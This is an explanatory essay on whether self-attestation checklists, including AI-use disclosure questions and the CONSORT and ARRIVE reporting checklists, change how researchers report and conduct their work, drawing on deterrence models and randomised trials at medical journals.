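# Do self-attestation checklists change how researchers use AI tools?

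## What a self-attestation is and how it could change conduct

A self-attestation is a person's or organisation's own statement that it met a requirement. Medical journals ask authors to complete checklists confirming that a trial report contains the details a guideline calls for. Machine-learning conferences ask people who submit papers similar questions. Some AI developers report on how they applied their safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Since large language models (LLMs), the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots, came into everyday use, many journals and conferences have also asked about the use of AI tools. The shortest version of the question on the submission page is "Did you use AI tools in this work?"

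A yes-or-no self-attestation can be answered with one click. The essay *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* accepts this format for the early period, when AI played a small part in writing. It proposes that authors now describe all their AI use to editors, and tell readers about it in proportion to the risk that it influenced the science. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, describe a rule of this more demanding kind at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. From 2027, every submission must include a section on AI use, covering tasks such as implementing methods, interpreting results or assisting with proofs.

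Suppose a journal adds the one-click question and its editor asks a year later whether it worked. She could be asking whether authors completed the form, which they all will have done if the website requires an answer, or whether they answered truthfully. She could be asking whether their papers now report more of what the rule requires, such as the name of the tool and the task it performed. Such completeness of reporting is not evidence that anyone did the study well. Or she could be asking about conduct, meaning whether authors used the tool differently, checked its output more closely, or stopped using it.

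One of these outcomes can occur without the others. An author who ticks "No" after using a chatbot for a month has completed the form but lied. Another truthfully ticks "Yes" and adds a sentence to the acknowledgements, so the paper reports more, but he keeps using the chatbot as before. A third stops using the chatbot because she would rather not declare it. Her conduct has changed, but her form and paper look the same as those of the author who lied. Most studies of attestations measure only completion or completeness of reporting, because anyone with the form and the paper can count them.

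It is harder to measure whether attestations are true and what researchers actually did. In *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie (2026) compared economists' statements of AI use with the output of an AI-text detector, software that estimates from wording whether a machine wrote a text. Among working papers issued after 2022, the detector flagged only about one in seven of those that disclosed AI use, and only about one in eight of the flagged papers carried a disclosure. Part of the mismatch is innocent, because about four in five of the disclosures that Fourie could classify concerned coding, data work, analysis or similar tasks, and cleaning a dataset with an LLM leaves no mark on the prose of an introduction. Neither count shows how many economists used AI.

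### Four ways a statement could work

The simplest possibility is that the form reminds people of the rule. An author who never read the journal's policy, or forgot it, sees it when submitting a paper. If so, the form should lead to some improvement even when nobody checks the answers, mostly among people who did not know the rule, and the improvement should shrink as the rule becomes familiar. Reporting should also improve before conduct does, because the experiments are over by the time an author reaches the submission page, and she can only add missing details to that paper.

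A signature may also commit people morally. Authors who used a chatbot and don't mention it are omitting a fact, but if they tick "No" they are lying, and some people won't lie even when it is safe. Experimenters have studied this tendency using honesty promises. If nobody checks the answers, this moral commitment should make authors with scruples answer more truthfully and have no effect on the rest. It may also lead to evasive wording, since a vague answer lets a reluctant author avoid disclosure without lying.

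A self-attestation could also change conduct by giving other people a specific claim to check. If a paper states "We used no AI for the analysis", a checker can look for evidence that contradicts it, which isn't possible when the paper doesn't mention AI. If nobody checks, and authors know it, attestation should not change conduct in this way. Authors who only suspect that someone might check could behave better for a while, until they learn that nobody does.

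Finally, an attestation can make a false answer punishable. An author accused of hiding AI use can say that she did not know the rule or read it differently, but a signed "No" removes most of that defence. If nobody checks the answers, this mechanism should also have no effect, however severe the penalty. A change in behaviour after an unchecked form therefore suggests that the form worked as a reminder or a commitment.

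### Content checks, audits and sanctions

"Checking" an attestation can mean a content check or an audit. In a content check, someone compares the attestation with the document it describes. If an author ticked "No" and the methods section mentions ChatGPT, a content check will catch it. An audit compares the attestation with evidence beyond the document, such as code, data, logs or a company's internal records. Running an AI-text detector is also a content check, because the detector's only input is the manuscript, but it can be wrong about an individual text.

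A sanction is a consequence for a false or missing attestation, such as a fine or the loss of a paper. In publishing, it may be a desk rejection, where editors or conference chairs reject a paper without peer review or regardless of its outcome. Checks and sanctions can exist separately. An editor can find a false answer and only ask for a correction, and a journal can threaten penalties that nobody is able to apply.

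The kind of check authors expect affects where they put their effort. They can satisfy a content check by adding a sentence to the paper, so only an audit puts pressure on how they do the research.

### When a false answer pays

An author who cares only about consequences complies when

c < p × F

where c is the cost of complying, p the probability that someone detects a violation, and F the penalty that follows. The reasoning is that of Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, for whom a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in other activities. In this bare inequality, doubling the checking does exactly as much as doubling the penalty. Becker reports that people with judicial experience tend to believe otherwise, and think that a change in the probability of conviction has more effect on offending than a change in the punishment.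 Either way, when p is zero the size of F is irrelevant.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition. Going back through the project's notes and writing an accurate account of AI use takes the author 1 hour. The journal catches 5% of false "No" answers and rejects those papers, and the author of a rejected paper then spends 60 hours reworking and resubmitting it. The expected penalty for a false "No" is therefore 0.05 × 60 = 3 hours. Since this is more than the 1 hour needed for an accurate account, the author tells the truth.

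Now let the truth itself be expensive. The author expects a "Yes" to make reviewers warier and values that harm at 4 hours. Calling this disclosure cost d, the condition becomes

c + d < p × F

and the left side is now 5 hours against an unchanged 3. The author ticks "No". To win her back the journal must catch more than one false answer in twelve, or raise the penalty above 100 hours, or persuade reviewers to mind less, so that d falls below 2.

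Being found out may also damage her standing, beyond the formal penalty. If that extra loss is x, the right side becomes p × (F + x). If x is 10 hours, that is 3.5 hours, which is still too little.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, build a fuller model of the same choice for people who post content on platforms such as YouTube. Viewers value work labelled as AI-made at only a fraction f of its quality v. If the platform catches an unlabelled piece, viewers cut its value again, by a factor k, and the creator pays a penalty. In the symbols used above, their payoffs rearrange so that a creator who uses AI does better by disclosing it when

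v(1 − f) < p × [F + v(1 − fk)]

The left side is the disclosure cost and the last term is the loss on exposure. The paper's illustrations use a detection rate of 60% and k = 0.8. At those values, a creator will disclose even without a formal penalty, provided viewers retain more than about 77% of the value. At a detection rate of 5%, which is far below the range the model assumes, viewers would have to retain about 99%.

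In the model, mandatory disclosure can also change conduct without a ban on AI. When penalties are high enough to rule out concealment, creators whose viewers most dislike AI stop using it, and the others use it openly. This raises the overall quality of content only if AI-made work is worse than human work. Wu and colleagues also assume that anyone the detector wrongly flags can clear their name on appeal without losing anything, which is doubtful outside the model. Under a rule that forbids AI use, if honest authors instead suffer the penalty with probability q, the deterrent shrinks from p × F to (p − q) × F.

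Fourie models an author whom no one will ever check. Staying silent carries a personal cost b, which may stand for honesty or for an outlet's expectations, and disclosing pays when

b > (s / n) × (1 − r)

Here s is the stigma of having operated the tool, n is the number of authors who share the suspicion when a statement doesn't name who used it, and r is the probability readers assign to AI use in a paper that doesn't disclose any. If readers assume that 90% of such papers used AI, disclosing adds only a tenth of the stigma. In its simplest form, the model implies that papers with disclosures should have more authors, but in Fourie's raw data disclosure was most common in solo papers, and the difference vanished once he compared papers by the same economist.

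### What disclosure costs in trust

In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona, published 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants on whether people trust someone less for disclosing AI use. Those who disclosed it were trusted less every time than those who did not. According to the university's account of the work, Ober (2025), *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Gentler wording, such as a note that AI only did the proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output, did not remove the drop. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, according to the journal's notice of the article, OBHDP (2025), *New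 article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*.

Trust fell most when a third party exposed the AI use. This means x is larger than d, so staying silent risks a greater loss of trust than disclosing, with probability p. In their account for the University of Arizona, the two researchers leave open whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes ordinary.

In a later experiment, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some, chosen at random, saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT; the rest saw a loading wheel. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without, a gap of just under half a standard deviation. People may especially want a human to write a dismissal letter, and the participants were judging a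 stranger. Schilke and Reimann nonetheless conclude, as the deterrence condition would suggest, that rational people may weigh this loss of trust against the risks of concealment, so a disclosure mandate needs robust enforcement to avoid burdening only those who obey it.

The penalty is not universal. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested 40 news readers with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and their questionnaire scores and subscriptions fell only with the detailed one. This is a problem for journals, because a statement needs detail to be worth checking. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, had 69 people with machine-learning or related training judge research abstracts, telling some of them who or what had written each version and leaving others to guess. Readers preferred human abstracts that an LLM had edited and liked wholly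 machine-written ones least. According to Leysen and colleagues' summary, those who knew the origin rated all the versions higher than those who had to guess. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) takes this as a sign that disclosure settles suspicions. It also cites a survey in which researchers gave reasons for not disclosing that had little to do with stigma, such as considering their use appropriate. But the labels on the abstracts came from the experimenters, so no reader was reacting to an author's own admission.

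The closest test of a submission form's AI-use statement is by Leysen and colleagues, who took 150 real ICLR submissions, replaced only that statement, and had six AI systems review the versions. When the statement disclosed AI help with writing, code or research, no system's ratings differed significantly from those it gave the same papers with a statement of no AI use. All six gave lower ratings on average when the statement attributed the whole work to AI, and three gave significantly lower ratings when it described an AI agent that had planned and run the experiments. In a simulation where one of those three systems alone decided on acceptance, its lower ratings raised the rejection risk of a paper otherwise in line for acceptance by 8 to 18 percentage points. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether the statement alone affects human reviewers. If human reviewers react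 the same way, authors who let AI do the most have the strongest reason to understate its role, and they can do so even if they tick "Yes".

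## Endorsing and checking the CONSORT checklist at medical journals

Medical journals were asking authors to follow checklists long before anyone asked about their use of chatbots. Perhaps the most prominent is the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, or CONSORT, which covers randomised trials, in which chance decides whether each patient receives the treatment or the comparison. A group of trialists, statisticians, epidemiologists and journal editors published it in 1996. The latest revision, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items and a diagram that shows how many patients entered the trial, dropped out and were included in the analysis. Next to each item, authors write where in the manuscript they report it.

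One checklist item is allocation concealment, which means hiding the order of treatment assignments until each patient has joined the trial. If a doctor enrolling patients can see that the next one will get the placebo, she may delay enrolling a very sick patient until the next place is in the treatment group. The two groups then differ from the start, even though a computer drew up the order at random. To conceal the order, trialists may have doctors phone a central office for each assignment or open numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes. Blinding is a separate precaution that keeps patients, doctors or assessors from knowing, after assignment, who got which treatment.

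The CONSORT item covers only the description of allocation concealment. Authors should name the mechanism and the steps they took to hide the allocation order, or say that they took none. Hopewell and colleagues warn against using the checklist to grade a trial's quality. But without the description, readers cannot tell whether the comparison was fair, and it is often missing. Speich, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers*, cite a study of 1,122 trials indexed in December 2012, half of which had no explanation of how allocation was concealed.

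### What endorsement means

A journal that endorses CONSORT may only mention it. In *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) counted a journal as an endorser if it had published an editorial supporting CONSORT, required or recommended in its instructions that authors follow it, or made authors submit a completed checklist or flow diagram. More than 600 journals endorsed CONSORT at the time.

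In a 2014 survey of 168 biomedical journals cited by Speich and colleagues, 106 mentioned CONSORT in their instructions to authors, but only 38 of those required a completed checklist. *Family medicine journals' endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* found that six of 43 journals in that field required authors to adhere to CONSORT.

*BMJ Open*, a large general medical journal, requires the checklist for trials. But when researchers screened its submissions in 2018 and 2019 for an experiment, four of the 28 trial manuscripts that had passed the editors' initial review came without one.

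### The Cochrane review of 2012

Turner and colleagues' paper summarises their review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. They gathered 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and looked at 27 outcomes, which were the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details about blinding and a total score. On 25 of the 27, trials were reported more completely in endorsing journals than in other journals. Five of those differences were statistically significant at the 1% level: allocation concealment, the method of generating the random order, the calculation of sample size, the scientific rationale in the introduction, and the total score.

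The share of trials with an adequate description of allocation concealment was 1.81 times as large in endorsing journals as in the others (a relative risk of 1.81, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.25 to 2.61). The difference in percentage points depends on the share in the other journals. If that share was 10%, the share in endorsing journals would be about 18%, and if it was 30%, about 54%. The evaluators were reading papers, so the ratio doesn't show how many trials actually concealed allocation.

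The figure is also an average over 16 evaluations whose results varied considerably. Turner and colleagues report that about 75% of this variation was beyond what chance would produce. The relative risk for the introduction was only 1.07, and it was no longer statistically significant when they excluded evaluations that did not strictly fit their definition of endorsement.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. With 27 outcomes tested at a 1% threshold, chance would produce about one false positive in every four such reviews, but this review found five significant results. However, no study in the review was randomised, so other differences between the journals could have produced the result. An early comparison included three journals that endorsed CONSORT (*The BMJ*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*) and one that did not (*The New England Journal of Medicine*). With only four journals,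 differences in their editors, statistical reviewing or contributors could be mistaken for an effect of CONSORT.

Comparing the same journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT removes some of these differences, but reporting may have been improving everywhere over the same years. Only 11 evaluations made this comparison, and 15 of the 27 outcomes had data from fewer than five of them.

Turner and colleagues also could not find out whether editors compared the checklists with the manuscripts, because journals seldom describe their procedures online. If most editors never did, the review measured the effect of a weak policy and provides little evidence about the effect of checklists that editors verify. Turner and colleagues conclude that endorsement "may" help, that reporting remains inadequate, and that journals have implemented their endorsement weakly.

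Four of the five authors declared a stake in the answer. Three made up the executive of the CONSORT group and had led the development of the guideline, and a fourth worked for CONSORT as research staff. Their caution and their choice of 99% intervals over the usual 95% count in their favour. Thirteen years later, Hopewell and colleagues, including two of those three leaders, repeat the count of 25 out of 27 and add that "a causal effect cannot be proven". The evidence is weaker still for other guidelines. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* reports that a review of nine of them reached no clear conclusion about endorsement.

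### Whether the completed forms are accurate

A few journals publish the checklists that authors submit, so anyone can compare them with the papers. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) examined 12 randomly chosen trials from *Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLOS ONE*. Six needed a specialised version of the checklist, for instance because they had randomised groups of people rather than individuals, but none included it. The researchers checked six core items in the other six trials and found that only one paper was fully consistent with its checklist.

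In one of the others, the authors had ticked allocation concealment. They wrote that they had made a card for each possible order of the test conditions and picked one blindly for each participant. This does not show how they kept the assignment hidden, or whether it came before the treatment.

Authors whose checklists do not match their papers are probably not lying. Blanco and colleagues suspect that many misread the items or do not know how much detail they require, and add that a completed checklist may falsely reassure editors. Twelve papers are too few to estimate an error rate. The study also compared the original checklists with the published papers, so some mismatches could have arisen during revision.

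In a later experiment at *BMJ Open*, all 24 manuscripts arrived with a completed checklist. Assessors checked each manuscript for eight core items and found, on average, fewer than five adequately reported (under 60%).

### A specialist's check at *BMJ Open*

That experiment, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), tested what happens when someone reads the submitted checklist. It randomly assigned 12 manuscripts to ordinary peer review and 12 to the same plus a content check. Both groups had submitted checklists, so the trial isolates the effect of the check but cannot show the effect of the checklist itself. Other researchers tested the effect of a checklist for animal studies in a randomised trial at *PLOS ONE*.

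David Blanco, the lead investigator, did the checking. He was then a PhD student with a background in statistics and had spent two years working on adherence to reporting guidelines. He used each author's checklist to find the passages on the eight items, judged whether they were adequate, and wrote a report with precise requests. For example, he asked authors to state exactly how they had generated the random order, and to name who was blinded rather than write only "double-blind". He added model sentences from the CONSORT guidance, and the journal's editor sent the report to the authors with the other reviews.

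Two senior researchers who did not know which manuscripts had received the extra check then scored the revised versions. Checked manuscripts adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 for the controls. After adjustment for starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Allocation concealment was among the items that improved most. Of the nine checked manuscripts that authors revised, six reached the full score and two more improved. Of the nine revised controls, three improved slightly, mostly in response to an ordinary reviewer's request.

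With 24 manuscripts, the interval runs from about a third of an item, which few readers would notice, to more than two and a half items. The journal rejected six manuscripts after review, three in each group, so these had no revisions to score. The researchers gave each one a score of eight minus its starting score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported trial is a success for the journal. That rule is debatable, but it did not create the result, because the difference was larger, at 1.75 items, among the 18 revised manuscripts.

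The difference falls to 0.03 items under the least favourable assumption, which is that all three rejected controls reached a full score and the three rejected manuscripts in the other group did not improve at all. This is far-fetched, since none of the nine revised controls reached a full score, but it shows how much the difference can depend on six manuscripts.

The design leaves other doubts. One person did all the checking, at one journal, and he was also running the trial. The assessors scored the same eight items that he had asked authors to fix, so the trial doesn't show whether the rest of each paper improved. He also saw only the manuscript and the checklist. If authors responded to his report by adding a sentence about opaque envelopes, their paper's score would have risen even if they had never used any.

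Earlier trials at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* lend the finding some support. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tested adding a statistical reviewer, suggesting that ordinary reviewers use a checklist, and doing both. Adding the statistician helped, as the title indicates, but according to Blanco and colleagues, suggesting the checklist did not. In 2011 the same team tested an additional review by a statistician who worked from reporting guidelines. Blanco and colleagues describe the benefit as slight and smaller than expected, although other researchers have since counted it as strong.

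### A reminder to peer reviewers

Specialists cost money, so *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a journal's existing reviewers could do the same work. In the intervention group, when a reviewer agreed to assess a manuscript, the editorial office sent an extra email. It listed ten important and often poorly reported items, briefly explained each, and asked the reviewer to check them and request whatever was missing. The control manuscripts went through the journal's usual review.

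The researchers ran the experiment twice. CONSORT-PR covered reports of finished trials at seven journals, including *The BMJ*, *PLOS Medicine* and *PLOS ONE*. The researchers randomised 510 manuscripts, and the journals published 243 of them. SPIRIT-PR, at *BMJ Open*, covered trial protocols, the plans that researchers write in advance, and used items from SPIRIT, the companion guideline to CONSORT. It ended with 178 published papers. In both experiments, assessors who did not know which group each manuscript was in scored the published version.

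The table converts the *BMJ Open* trial's results from items out of eight to percentage points, so that all three experiments are on the same scale.

| Trial | Who checked | Papers analysed | Items adequately reported, control group | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ Open* trial | CONSORT specialist | 24 | 71% | 17.9 (3.9 to 32.3) |
| CONSORT-PR | Reviewers with a reminder | 243 | 66.6% | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
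| SPIRIT-PR | Reviewers with a reminder | 178 | 45.6% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |

Neither reminder had a detectable effect. The trials were large enough for this to be informative. Speich and colleagues designed CONSORT-PR to detect a rise from 56% to 70%, and its interval excludes a gain that large, but not a gain of a few points. In the protocols, authors reported fewer than half of the items adequately, so a lack of room for improvement cannot explain the result there.

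The comparison with the specialist is less certain than the averages suggest. The intervals for the *BMJ Open* trial and CONSORT-PR overlap between about 4 and 8 points, so a small benefit from a specialist and a modest one from a reminder are both possible. The trials also used different items and scored papers at different stages. But *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, reports a similar result for reviewers. It pooled two studies with 152 manuscripts at *Medicina Clínica* and found no clear effect on the final manuscript when reviewers used a reporting checklist.

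Reviews from the two 2023 trials give clear evidence that the reminder email changed what reviewers did. In *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues examined the reviews of 533 manuscripts from these trials. In the reminder group, at least one reviewer asked for clarification on 21.1% of the ten items, compared with 13.1% in the control group, a difference of 8.0 points (interval 4.9 to 11.1).

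Most of that gain then disappeared. Among manuscripts that the journals went on to publish, the difference in requests was only 4.2 points. When Ramirez and colleagues counted only the changes that authors made, it was 2.6 points, close to the 2.7 measured in the published papers of CONSORT-PR. The reminder may therefore have had a real effect that was too small for a trial of that size to distinguish from chance.

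These losses suggest why a specialist might do better. Blanco checked every core item in every manuscript, told authors what to add and gave them an example. The reminded reviewers were unpaid subject experts who had to judge the whole paper and did not necessarily know CONSORT better than the authors did. Even with the reminder, they raised only about a fifth of the items. No trial has tested these differences separately, so it is unclear whether Blanco did better because of his knowledge of the guideline, the time he spent or the precision of his requests.

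He averaged 87 minutes per manuscript. At that pace, checking the 510 manuscripts in CONSORT-PR would have taken about 740 hours, spread over seven journals and two years. That is a modest amount of work for a large publisher but a burden for a small journal with volunteer editors, and it covers only eight items. Speich and colleagues note that the journal *Trials* has nonetheless appointed expert reviewers for this purpose, and they urge other journals to do the same.

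### Implementation after the 2025 update

Hopewell and colleagues strongly recommend that authors submit a completed CONSORT 2025 checklist with the manuscript, showing where each item appears, and that the checklist be published as supplementary material. Publishing it lets readers compare the answers with the paper, even if editors did not. But Hopewell and colleagues do not make anyone at the journal responsible for checking the answers.

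Moher, Boutron and colleagues, who lead the guideline, call implementation by journals "the real litmus test" in *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials*, a commentary on the update. They complain of vague phrases such as "we encourage the use of reporting guidelines", and they cannot tell whether journal staff read all the completed checklists, a random selection or none. They want journals to move from passive endorsement to active enforcement. They also state without qualification that using reporting guidelines improves reports of randomised trials, but the study they cite is the 2011 trial of an additional statistical review, which is evidence for a specialist's check, not for endorsement.

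Another approach is to help authors before anyone checks their papers. The 2025 update comes with an expanded checklist that breaks each item into its essential parts, modelled partly on an online writing aid that had moderately improved reporting in an earlier trial. But an online tool that built a customised checklist for authors revising their papers made no difference, and Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) found no reliable improvement from writing templates with the guideline's items built in (*There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*). Length may be another obstacle. The detailed CONSORT checklist is 12 pages long, and *Complete reporting of clinical trials requires more than journal articles*, an editorial on the update, doubts that authors can easily fit every item into an article.

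Researchers' accounts help to explain why the form alone changes so little. *What influences whether researchers adhere to healthcare reporting guidelines successfully?* (Harwood, Albury and colleagues, 2026) combined 18 qualitative studies of people who had used CONSORT or similar guidelines. One researcher called the form "administrative busywork" and had never known an editor or reviewer to challenge a claim that a paper met every item. A few were more likely to comply if they thought the journal would enforce the rule. Both remarks fit the deterrence condition that a penalty only deters people if someone checks whether they complied.

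Many objections, however, were unrelated to checking. Researchers misunderstood items, could not tell which ones applied to their study, or ran into word limits. Those who first saw the checklist at submission tended to resent it, whereas some who used a guideline while planning a study found it valuable. A reporting checklist is most likely to change how a trial is conducted when researchers use it during planning, because the trial has not yet happened. We cannot tell from these accounts how often this occurs, and the researchers who volunteered them may be unusually interested in guidelines.

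Harwood and colleagues, nearly all of whom belong to a network that promotes reporting guidelines, call relying on enforcement alone short-sighted. An item that authors misread is hard to enforce fairly. Some researchers also feared that admitting an omission would make their study look worse, which is another way disclosure could count against them. One warned that a question that assumes everyone took a certain step could "force people to lie/mislead". One suggested remedy was to tell authors what to write if they had not taken the step, such as that no publicly accessible protocol exists.

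## The animal-research checklist at PLOS ONE and the Nature journals

The *BMJ Open* experiment could not show what a checklist does by itself. Testing that requires a journal to request a checklist from some authors but not others, without reading the answers. *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal, did this in 2015 with reports of animal experiments.

The guideline was ARRIVE, short for Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments ("in vivo" means in living animals). Kilkenny, Browne and colleagues (2010) introduced it in *Improving Bioscience Research Reporting*. Its 20 items to report include how the animals lived, how many there were and how researchers assigned them to groups.

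A 2012 consensus statement by Landis and colleagues identified four details as the most important to report: whether researchers assigned animals to groups at random, whether the person measuring the outcome was blinded, how the researchers chose the number of animals, and whether they left any out of the analysis. Random assignment matters because a researcher who fills the treatment group with the first mice she can catch may be comparing slow mice with fast ones.

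More than a thousand journals have endorsed ARRIVE, according to Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues (2020) in *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0*, the revised version. But Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues (2018), in *ARRIVE has not ARRIVED*, found no meaningful difference in reporting between journals that support the guideline and journals that don't.

Authors who say they followed ARRIVE are often wrong. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, which covered one country's animal research, found such a statement in 18 of 250 papers from 2018, and none of the 18 came close to full compliance. Three papers in the study came with a completed checklist, and the answers did not match the text. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of thigmotactic behaviour* covered 181 rodent studies and found 22 papers that claimed to follow ARRIVE without supplying a checklist.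 Thirteen of them mentioned random allocation, but only five explained how the researchers did it.

Some journals' requirements can make it unclear what authors are attesting. *Reporting preclinical gene therapy studies* notes that two journals require authors to state or confirm that their experiments comply with ARRIVE, although ARRIVE is a guideline on what to report, not on how to run an experiment.

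### The trial at *PLOS ONE*

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports the IICARus trial, the most direct randomised test of a checklist whose answers nobody verifies. At the time, *PLOS ONE* published about 32,000 articles a year, some 5,000 of them on animal experiments, and encouraged authors to follow ARRIVE without requiring a checklist. Between March and June 2015, the researchers randomly assigned 1,689 newly submitted animal-research manuscripts, 845 to a checklist group and 844 to the journal's usual process.

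Authors in the checklist group received an email saying that their manuscript could not advance until they sent a completed ARRIVE checklist, listing the page where they had addressed each item. If they still had not sent one after a second request, the manuscript advanced anyway. Sena, one of the trial's leaders, called the checklist mandatory in a conference abstract, as the email had, but the journal did not enforce it. Of the 332 papers in this group that *PLOS ONE* eventually accepted, 31 never had a checklist.

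Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, but the authors did not know that. The researchers kept the experiment secret from authors, editors and reviewers. If an author asked about the extra request, staff were to attribute it to differences within the editorial team, but no author asked. Authors therefore had some reason to expect that an editor would read their checklist, which should have made it more effective than one they knew to be a formality.

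The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 from the control group and 332 from the checklist group. The abstract mistakenly gives the total as 762, but the full text uses 672 throughout, which matches the sum of the two groups. The acceptance rates were similar, at 54.7% for controls and 51.3% for the checklist group, so there is no sign that the checklist changed which papers were accepted.

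Before scoring the papers, the team removed the completed checklists and nearly all traces of the journal's name. Two trained assessors then read each paper without knowing its group, and a third settled their disagreements. The assessors answered about 100 questions per paper, covering the 20 ARRIVE items, split into 38 subitems. They agreed well on most questions but no better than chance on a few, which suggests that authors may not have understood those items either.

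No paper in either group complied fully. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant subitems in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group. The only subitem that improved significantly was the description of animal husbandry, such as the light cycle, temperature, food and water. It was adequate in 52.1% of control papers and 74.1% of checklist papers.

Husbandry is probably among the easiest details to add after the experiment, because laboratories tend to keep animals under standard conditions and an author can describe them in a sentence without admitting any weakness in the study. Husbandry is also less important for judging the result. When Percie du Sert and colleagues asked experts to rank the items for the 2020 revision, husbandry went into a lower-priority "Recommended Set", and randomisation, blinding, sample size and exclusions into the "Essential 10".

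The requests also kept manuscripts in the editorial office longer, with a median of nine days in the checklist group compared with six for the controls, although this includes the time authors took to reply.

### Was full compliance too strict a test?

The trial's main outcome was the share of papers that met all 38 subitems, which almost guaranteed a null result. If authors reported each subitem 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 14% of papers (0.95³⁸) would comply fully. Hair and colleagues knew that full compliance was close to zero and designed the trial to detect a rise from 1% to 10%. When the typical paper meets fewer than half of the subitems, a checklist could improve reporting considerably without any paper meeting them all.

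The four details from the 2012 consensus statement are a fairer test because they are few and important. Five of 340 control papers (1.5%) reported all four, compared with three of 332 (0.9%) in the checklist group. Reporting of blinding and exclusions hardly changed. The share of papers reporting a sample-size calculation roughly doubled, but only from 3.5% to 7.6%.

Randomisation is the exception, with 41.5% of papers in the checklist group stating whether the researchers had assigned animals at random, compared with 29.1% in the control group. Hair and colleagues did not test this difference for significance because they had not planned the comparison in advance. Their counts imply a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 20 percentage points for the difference. Chance is an unlikely explanation if we consider this item alone, but a more likely one given the many other items they examined.

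In the table of all 38 subitems, the checklist group did better on 29, worse on six and the same on three, which hints at a small general benefit. Most of the differences are a few points, and they are not independent evidence, because one careful author can raise many subitems at once. The trial was also too small to detect such differences reliably, since Hair and colleagues planned it to find changes of about 20 points in a subitem. Their conclusion that an unchecked checklist has "little or no impact" is therefore fair, though the results lean towards "little". The choice of outcome did not hide a large effect, at least on the details that matter most. For blinding, the counts are hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about six points.

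The trial provides little evidence for two of the four mechanisms by which an attestation could work, reminder and moral commitment. Authors received a reminder of every item and had to say where they had addressed it. Most then published papers that omitted more than half of what the guideline requires.

### The Nature journals' checklist

The Nature journals adopted a stricter policy in May 2013. Authors in the life sciences had to complete a checklist stating whether they had taken certain measures against bias and where in the paper they reported this. *Three Approaches to Support Reproducible Research* (2019), by three editors, Kousta, Pastrana and Swaminathan, says that reviewers could see the answers and editors monitored whether authors complied.

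Some of the researchers behind IICARus also led the evaluation of this policy. For *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (2019), the NPQIP Collaborative Group collected 448 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 223 from before the change and 225 from after it. For each one, a researcher looked for a paper on a similar topic, published at about the same time in another publisher's journal. As in IICARus, two trained assessors scored each paper without seeing its authors' names or date, and a third settled disagreements.

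Before the change, none of 203 Nature-group papers on animal experiments addressed all four key details. Afterwards, 31 of 189 did (16.4%). Among the matched papers, one of 164 did before the change and one of 189 did after.

The table shows these results alongside those from *PLOS ONE*. A Nature-group or matched paper counts as reporting randomisation, blinding or a sample-size calculation if its authors said whether or not they had done it. The two teams defined some items differently, so the changes are easier to compare than the levels.

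| Share of papers reporting | *PLOS ONE*, no checklist | *PLOS ONE*, unchecked checklist | Nature journals, before | Nature journals, after | Matched papers, before | Matched papers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 29% | 42% | 10% | 68% | 6% | 12% |
| Blinding | 19% | 19% | 6% | 63% | 2% | 5% |
| Sample-size calculation | 4% | 8% | 4% | 64% | 1% | 3% |
| Exclusions | 13% | 14% | 14% | 31% | 10% | 12% |
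| All four | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0% | 16.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

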